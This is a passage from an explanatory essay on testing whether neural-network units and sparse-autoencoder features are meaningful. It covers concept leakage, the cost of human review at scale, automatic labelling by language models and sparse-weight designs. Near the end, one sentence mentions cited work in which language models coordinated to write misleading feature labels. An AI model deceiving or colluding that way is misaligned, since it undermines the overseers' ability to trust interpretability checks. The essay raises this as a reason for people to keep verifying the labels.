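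In Zhang and Wang's alternative, a language model reads a feature's description and ranks three inputs by how strongly the feature should respond, with one input each from its low, medium and high responses. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. Zhang and Wang checked this test on 80 artificial features with known meanings, for which they wrote false descriptions that swapped the inputs causing medium and high responses. The true description scored higher than the false one for all 80 features. On tests that measure only whether a feature responds, it scored higher for at most 22.

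They then applied it to features from more than 600 sparse autoencoders. For the quarter of features that contribute most to a layer's total activity, the ranking was right 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the others. The gap is small, and it was absent in two of the seven autoencoder designs. But it is unfortunate that the ranking was less accurate for very active features, because a mistake about one of them affects the explanation of many answers. Pan and Zhang's user gives every unit the same attention, and could reasonably give more to the units with the largest total response.

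### Information in the exact values

Even a unit that has the right name and responds in all the right places can leak information through its exact values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines this leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the correct answer, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the unit's exact value. H measures the uncertainty that remains about y, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

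Suppose a set of images is half 4s and half 7s, and all of them contain a horizontal line. Knowing that an image contains a line doesn't help identify the digit, so the uncertainty about the digit is 1 bit. Now suppose the line detector outputs more than 1 for 90% of the 7s but only 10% of the 4s. Knowing whether the output is above 1 reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so 0.53 bits of information about the digit have leaked.

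Leakage can occur even when the concepts are well chosen. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a model that must tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, such as "is a 4" and "is a 5". A 3 and an 8 get the same yes-or-no answers, because neither is a 4 or a 5. Their exact scores differ, because the scores also reflect how close an image is to the border between "4" and "not 4". *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage grows with the number of random concepts. None of the three remedies it examined, including one that removes correlations between concepts, prevented leakage completely, so Pan and Zhang's milder correlation penalty probably wouldn't either.

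*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes between a concept's value leaking information about the answer and leaking information about other concepts. Low leakage does not prove that a model relies on its concepts. One of the four designs compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored close to zero on both kinds of leakage because it bypassed the concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

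*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that a person's correction can make a leaky model less accurate, because the correction replaces the exact value with only the intended information. In the example, a user who sets the value for every horizontal line to exactly 1 removes the clue that separated the 4s from the 7s. One remedy is to pass on only yes-or-no values from the start, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this ad hoc.

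### What happens when the user is asked again

Each extra round of the loop gives the user another chance to accept a meaningless unit by mistake. Suppose a user wrongly accepts a meaningless unit 10% of the time, and each round of training replaces a rejected unit with another meaningless one. The chance of rejecting all five units in five rounds is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the chance of accepting at least one is about 41%.

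| Chance of accepting a meaningless unit | One round | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 14% | 14% | 36% | 53% |
| 33% | 33% | 70% | 86% |

Nobody has measured the real rate for feature maps of digits. The last two rows use Bolukbasi and colleagues' results for random sentences. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets and they disagreed on another 38%, so a single annotator saw a pattern in about 33% on average (14% plus half of 38%). These rates may be too high for the loop, because seeing a pattern in ten sentences is a looser standard than finding a meaningful concept, and sentences from one source often do share a topic.

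The calculation also assumes that each round brings a new unit and an independent chance of a mistake. If a rejected unit hardly changes and the user judges consistently, asking about it again adds little risk. The stopping rule increases the risk, though, because a false acceptance can lead to another round.

Accepted units are most likely to be meaningless in later rounds, because the easy features have already been found. Suppose the user accepts 90% of meaningful units and 10% of meaningless ones. If 30% of the units in an early round are meaningful, the user accepts 27% of all units correctly and 7% wrongly, so about a fifth of the accepted units are meaningless. If only 5% are meaningful in a late round, the figures are 4.5% and 9.5%, so about two thirds of the accepted units are meaningless, even though the user is judging just as carefully.

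### Selecting units that look clear

How clear a unit looks depends partly on the unit and partly on which sample images the user happens to see. Choosing the clearest-looking units therefore favours both units that are clear and units whose sample images happened to make them look clear. If half of the variation in apparent clarity comes from the choice of images, a unit that looks two points clearer than average can be expected to look only one point clearer on new images. Zimmermann and colleagues saw something like this when they made their test harder. The units that people had predicted best in the easy version did not necessarily stay predictable.

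The sparsity penalty may add to the problem by making maps tidier, since one bright spot on a blank background gives the user something definite to point at. Colin and colleagues found that people could better locate and describe the features of models with more concentrated responses, but they compared only six models. Zimmermann and colleagues compared individual units and found no reliable link between people's accuracy and either how rarely a unit responded or how concentrated its response was. So a tidy map may make a unit look clear without making its behaviour easier to predict.

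Other measurable stand-ins are no more reliable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common quality measures, including sparsity, for sparse autoencoders trained on images. The measures did not correlate with one another or with a score that the researchers had checked in a user study.

### Better ways to check a unit

The user could first look at the sample maps and write down what the unit seems to detect. The computer would then show unseen images chosen to expose particular mistakes. Some should produce medium responses, because people understand those least. Some should contain the named pattern without activating the unit, and others should do the reverse. If anyone plans to reuse the detector on a new dataset, the test also needs images from that dataset. Images chosen purely at random would often fail to reveal a rare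 second meaning.

A prediction test is stricter than a yes-or-no question. For example, the user could see ten pairs of new images, choose the one in each pair that activates the unit more, and accept the unit only after at least nine correct answers. Someone who guesses would pass 1.1% of the time, which gives a 5% chance of a false acceptance over five rounds. But if people can reach 60% accuracy by elimination, as they did on ResNet-50, those chances rise to 4.6% per round and 21% over five rounds. The test would also reject a unit that people predict correctly 92% of the time in about one of every five attempts.

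*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, recommends subtracting the accuracy people reach without an explanation from the accuracy they reach with one. For ResNet-50, subtracting Colin and colleagues' control result from Zimmermann and colleagues' 83% leaves a gain of 23 points. The clicking test mostly avoids the problem of people succeeding without an explanation, and it suits the loop well because a feature map already records where a unit responds. If a unit is active in a tenth of the cells on each image, random clicks would hit an active cell on three images in a row once in a thousand attempts.

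Such tests are affordable for a small network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that collecting answers from 30 people for each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing the MNIST network's 30 units once would cost about $110.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Two independent judges who each wrongly accept 10% of meaningless units would both accept the same one only 1% of the time. In practice, judges who look at the same misleading images will often be misled together, so each should see a different sample. Judges can also agree often by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators agreed on 82% of the random mixtures of neurons. But they saw patterns in about 91% of them on average, and two people who say "yes" that often would agree about 83% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the survey recommends, corrects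 for chance and would be about zero here.

None of these checks shows what the network does with a unit. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that explanations must also be testable through controlled experiments. For the crossbar detector, a researcher could erase the crossbar from a "4" and see whether the unit stops responding. They could then restore the image, set the unit's output to zero and see whether the probability of "4" falls. To look for leakage, they could raise or lower the unit's response by 10% wherever it is active. If that changes many of the network's answers, the next layer depends on more than the presence of a line.

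Altering units can also show that two names describe the same job. Zhang and Wang studied one feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, and a person would reasonably have given them separate names. They then added each feature's output to a language model's calculation in 18 prompts where neither feature was naturally active. The first raised the model's score for the word "aim" in 15 prompts and the second in 16, and their effects on the model's output were very similar.

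## Could the loop work on large modern networks?

GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 6,400 units in each of its 48 layers, compared with thirty in all of Pan and Zhang's largest network. Researchers often study a single layer of a newer model with a sparse autoencoder, which typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged features of the language model Gemma-2-9B, along with machine-written descriptions of those features. They gave 473 answers in 371 minutes, or about 47 seconds each, which is a realistic time per answer for the loop. The table shows how many hours a user of the loop would spend on one layer at that rate.

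| Layer | Units | All accepted at first sight | Half accepted in each round | One accepted in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 84 | 167 | 267,000 |
| Small sparse autoencoder | 16,384 | 214 | 428 | 1.75 million |
| Large sparse autoencoder | 262,144 | 3,422 | 6,845 | 449 million |

The last column shows the maximum under the loop's rules, which is completely impractical, since 267,000 hours is more than 130 years of full-time work for one person. The workloads in the other columns are more manageable. At the $70 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid their experts, one look at every unit would cost about $280,000 for GPT-2 XL and about $4.6 million for a model with five million neurons, which a large AI company could afford.

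The time per answer also depends on the question. People who checked a bird classifier's prototypes for coloured squares needed only 1.3 seconds for each one, but a prediction test with ten pairs of images would probably take minutes per unit.

### Layers that wait for one another

Hiring more people would shorten each round, but the rounds would still have to happen one after another. A hundred people could review 6,400 units in 50 minutes. They would then wait while the computer retrained the rejected units and every later layer, and they could not start on the second layer until the first was frozen. If the users accept half of the remaining units each time, a layer of 6,400 takes 13 rounds and the 48 layers take 624. At one day per round, that is about 20 months.

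Reviewing several layers at once would be faster, but users would then approve units whose inputs were still changing, which the loop's order is meant to prevent.

Freezing could also stop a unit from becoming more useful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If a user had approved the neuron at the first stage, freezing it would have kept its name accurate but prevented it from becoming a better detector. Training longer before each review would help, but it would make the rounds even slower.

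### Attention has no feature map

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between MLP layers and attention layers. The MLP layers contain ordinary units and process each token separately. The attention layers move information between tokens, and Pan and Zhang's question doesn't fit these layers well.

An attention layer consists of several heads. A head in GPT-2 computes a list of 64 numbers, called a query, for each token that might receive information, and another list of 64, called a key, for each token that might supply it. The head multiplies the matching entries of a query and a key, adds up the products and divides by 8 to get a score. A high score means the receiving token takes in a lot of information from the supplying token.

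So the head produces a score for every pair of tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, where each token can draw on itself and everything before it, that makes 500,500 scores. A user could look at a map of them, but would have to judge a relation, such as "this pronoun refers to that name", which neither token shows alone.

Researchers can break the scores down further. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) sets out to replace all of GPT-2's attention and MLP components with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that reproduce a component's behaviour using a few active features at a time. Attention needs two separate designs, one for queries and keys and one for the information that moves between tokens. About 10 to 20 query features and a similar number of key features are active per token. With 15 of each, 225 combinations of query and key features could affect the score for a single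 pair of tokens. A user might approve "pronoun" as a query feature and "name" as a key feature without learning whether the head connects them.

### Features with no simple name

Some units look meaningless because the user examines them one at a time. The Alignment Forum essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have enough units to represent each pattern separately and still spread the patterns across units. A user would reject both units in the earlier example, *h* + *v* and *h* − *v*, for this reason.

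Other units may track something simple that few people would think of. Suppose a unit responds when the model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain. It might be active after "my name is", at the start of a list and before the last word of a joke. These examples have no topic in common, so most users would see a random mixture. An expert in information theory might recognise the pattern, which is a reason to choose users who know a lot about how language models work.

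A yes-or-no verdict may also be too coarse. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, link concepts to ranges of a neuron's output. In an invented example, values from 1 to 2 might go with legal texts and values from 5 to 6 with medical ones. They found that altering a neuron only within one concept's range did much less damage to other concepts and to the model's general performance than masking the whole neuron. The loop cannot accept one range and reject another.

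### Do ordinary neurons need correcting?

Pan and Zhang's worry that ordinary training would produce too few meaningful units seemed justified for language models in 2023. In one study of a small model, a rater scored neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Cammarata's 2026 audit of the much larger Qwen3-32B had very different results. Roughly 90% of cases have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. The audit is preliminary, and the figures depend on how many weak responses one counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata puts little weight on the overall score and included it because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

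Cammarata's work on image models is more directly relevant to the loop. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. Designers have since changed the architecture of such networks to help their deep layers learn. With these changes, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, even though the model size and training data stayed the same. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A small one might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

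If these results hold up, better architecture achieves much of what the loop is meant to do, without human review. The results also suggest that a unit may be rejected because its layer is badly designed, in which case retraining it in the same layer would not fix the problem.

Other researchers reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons do to the model's output. Each MLP neuron in a transformer has a fixed list of numbers, and when the neuron is active, the model adds a multiple of that list to a running total that all later layers take as input. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied these additions, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

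One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" to answers about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by its inputs, it looks like the cat-and-car unit, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases rather than of neurons, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%.

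The computer could easily show users this extra evidence by listing, next to the feature map, the answers that each unit makes more likely. For the early layers of a deep network, though, the list would be reliable only if a unit's output kept its meaning as it passed through later layers. Shone and Dunlap found that outputs roughly keep their meaning across most layers.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion study to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron responses for each input to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their output was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. A user who sees mostly strong examples therefore sees the responses that matter most, which partly answers the earlier worry about judging units by their extremes.

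For some tasks, the number of neurons to check may also be small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations built from neurons need no more parts than those built from sparse-autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

Neurons have done fairly well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them with either an AI agent or a similarity search. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

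Not everyone accepts that the old view was wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues also write that some neurons are polysemantic. Nanda's second objection, reported by Hindustan Times, would apply even if every neuron had a clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when combined with a neuron for socks, so approving neurons individually can't rule out a bad combination. Shone and Dunlap's results give this objection some support, because they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong.

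If only a tenth of units need correcting, the user's job becomes finding the bad units instead of building up a set of good ones. In a model with five million neurons, reviewing half a million doubtful ones would still take 6,500 hours, and a person or program would first have to identify them.

### Letting a language model answer

The obvious candidate is another language model. In the method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the process has three steps:

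1. One model reads texts that activate a unit, with the unit's response marked on each token, and writes a short description.
2. A model that sees only the description predicts the unit's response to each token of other texts.
3. The computer compares the predictions with the real responses.

Suppose a unit's real responses to four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the predictions are 0, 6, 2 and 4. The real responses average 3, and their squared differences from that average add up to 9 + 25 + 9 + 1 = 44. The squared prediction errors add up to 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. The description therefore explains 1 − 8/44, or 82%, of the variation. In 2023, GPT-4's descriptions explained more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which is the source of the 1.7% figure.

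The loop could accept a unit automatically if its score passed a chosen limit. But a low score might mean either that the unit is meaningless or that its description is bad. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that the usual approach forces a single description on neurons that have several meanings, which makes the description too vague. It also criticises methods that never revise their first description. *NeuronScope* instead uses several AI agents and revises each description according to how well it matches the neuron's responses.

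Tigges and colleagues likewise let agents run experiments on neurons before describing them. A judge model then used the descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a passage. But the alternative passages were random text, and most neurons don't respond to most text, so a vague description can do well on this test. The test gives little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be on near misses, such as a text about Denver for a neuron that detects Colorado.

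In their second, more demanding test, they switched a neuron off, which made the language model worse, and then filled in the responses that a simulation predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The result covers only strong responses, but it tests whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model's performance. Agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Users of Pan and Zhang's loop cannot test an idea in this way.

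### What the scores missed

The main danger is that one language model writes a plausible but wrong description and another approves it. DECODE is a program for catching such mistakes. Kim and colleagues used it on 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each described every feature, and three tests scored each description.

The experts looked at a small number of features in three stages. They first compared similar features to see whether two of them split a concept arbitrarily. Then they checked whether each feature's description matched the texts that activated it. When a description didn't match, they decided whether it had missed a pattern in the wording or the topic, or whether the feature was "noisy" and had no pattern to describe. The program learned from each expert's answers and labelled the remaining features.

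By these labels, 45–51% of the features were well explained and 43–46% were noisy. So most of the failures came from the autoencoder, and better descriptions wouldn't fix them.

Kim and colleagues also tried classifying features using only the automatic scores, with fixed limits. They compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from a language model. The score-only method recognised 10% of the noisy features in this set and classified 58% of them as well explained. The experts' sessions recognised 67–87% of the noisy features.

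In the loop, such mistakes would be permanent. If a layer had 7,000 noisy features and 58% of them passed the scoring, about 4,000 meaningless features would be frozen and later layers would build on them. The true number might be lower, since the reference set consists of cases the program showed the experts because they were difficult.

However, the experts recognised only 55–75% of the well-explained features, while the score-only method recognised 84%. Whether a strict user or a lenient program is better depends on whether rejecting good units does more harm than keeping bad ones. Pan and Zhang's loop gives rejected units another chance, which is a reason to prefer a strict user there.

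Some failures appeared only when an expert compared two features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". Another was active only on "state". Each had an accurate description, but the first feature was not active on "state", for no reason a person would recognise. Pan and Zhang's user, who judges each unit separately, would probably accept both.

Extending a few human answers to thousands of features also worked badly. Kim and colleagues used an F1 score averaged over the five categories.

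| Source of the labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert's session, including labels the program added | 0.37–0.41 |
| Only the labels one expert gave by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| Only the labels the program added | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined score of 0.62 reflects careful human work, because at least one expert had labelled every feature in the reference set by hand. Although it looks like a big improvement, it is no evidence about the other 16,151 features. The machine's suggestions could also mislead experts. One expert read the descriptions before the examples, and later changed three verdicts that Kim and colleagues attribute to this habit.

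The describing models in this test were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger ones would probably miss fewer patterns, and a stronger judge might notice when no pattern exists. But Kim and colleagues cite work in which language models coordinated to write misleading feature labels, and a more capable model could do this better, so a person would need to keep checking some of the answers.

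### Making the parts readable by design

Developers can also constrain a network so that fewer of its parts confuse the people judging them. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, about 999 of every 1,000 in the sparsest ones. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. Each unit then connects to few others, so a person can follow what happens to its output.

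The researchers isolated the part of a model that does a particular job by removing as many units as they could without spoiling the model's performance on that job. One job was to end a piece of text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that began it. In one model, an early unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The isolated parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with equal overall performance.

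These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A larger sparse model can be more capable and easier to interpret than a smaller one, but nobody has trained a competitive chatbot this way.

This training sets a fixed limit on the number of connections in the network. People interpret the network only afterwards, so their verdicts don't affect the training. Pan and Zhang's sparsity penalty applies to the units' outputs, not their connections, so an accepted unit can still influence every unit in the next layer. Sparse weights would make their output stage, which people don't judge, much easier to inspect.

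Language models with concept layers have units whose meanings are chosen before training. Chung-En Sun and colleagues built one in 2025 by asking a language model to list concepts relevant to a task, then using another model to score how well each training text matched each concept. The network learned to predict these scores and to base its answers on them. It classified texts nearly as accurately as an ordinary model. Writing text requires far more than a short list of concepts can express, so the version for that task also has unnamed units, and a penalty during training discourages them from encoding the named concepts.

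Here a machine chooses and labels the concepts, and people can check either step. Guide Labs' results for Steerling-8B, described earlier, suggest that a concept layer can work in a much larger model, with a far smaller penalty than sparse weights carry. But as in other concept bottlenecks, nobody has approved the units and attention heads in the layers below.

### Stepping in during training

Pausing training for human input is already practical, at least on small networks. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows a layer's activity as a scatter plot. Each dot is a training example, its colour shows the correct class, and a black border marks one the network misclassified. The user can drag single dots or the centre of a whole class to a better position.

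The computer turns these movements into an extra loss term that measures how far the network's classes differ from the user's arrangement in position, compactness and separation. This term counts about as much as the usual loss, so training doesn't have to follow a bad suggestion completely.

Fourteen people used the tool to improve two classifiers. One sorted small photographs into 10 classes, and the other recognised physical activities from wearable sensors. Participants could step in after 25, 30, 35 and 40 passes through the training data. Their strategies included making classes more compact and moving them apart. Geissler and colleagues report better accuracy and faster learning than with ordinary training, but warn that users can introduce their own biases.

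The participants' intuition may explain less of this gain than it seems to, because the plot shows the correct classes and a user who drags them apart is mostly repeating information already in the labels. A program that automatically pulled each class together would be a useful comparison, much like accepting units at random in Pan and Zhang's loop. The user can reshape a whole layer with a few movements, however many units it has, so the method scales well in that respect. But tidy groups in the plot don't show that any individual unit has learned a meaningful feature.

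Interactive Training, an open-source tool from 2025 by Wentao Zhang, Yang Lu and Yuntian Deng, lets a person or an AI agent change a training run without restarting it. They can adjust settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), replace the training data, or go back to an earlier saved version. In one test, GPT-2 got better results when a person adjusted the learning rate by hand than when it followed a fixed schedule. In another, a language model monitored the training records and rescued a run whose learning rate was far too high. In a third, the developers kept training a model on new data from its users.

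The controls in both tools could support a version of the loop for larger networks, although neither tool tests whether a unit is meaningful. An agent would pause training after each round, describe and test every unit, and freeze the ones that passed. Before the agent moved to the next layer, a person would check 300 randomly chosen accepted units, and the rest would have only the agent's approval. If all 300 were good, the person could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted units in that layer were bad by the same standard. At 47 seconds per unit, the check would take about four hours per layer, or 188 hours for the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL.
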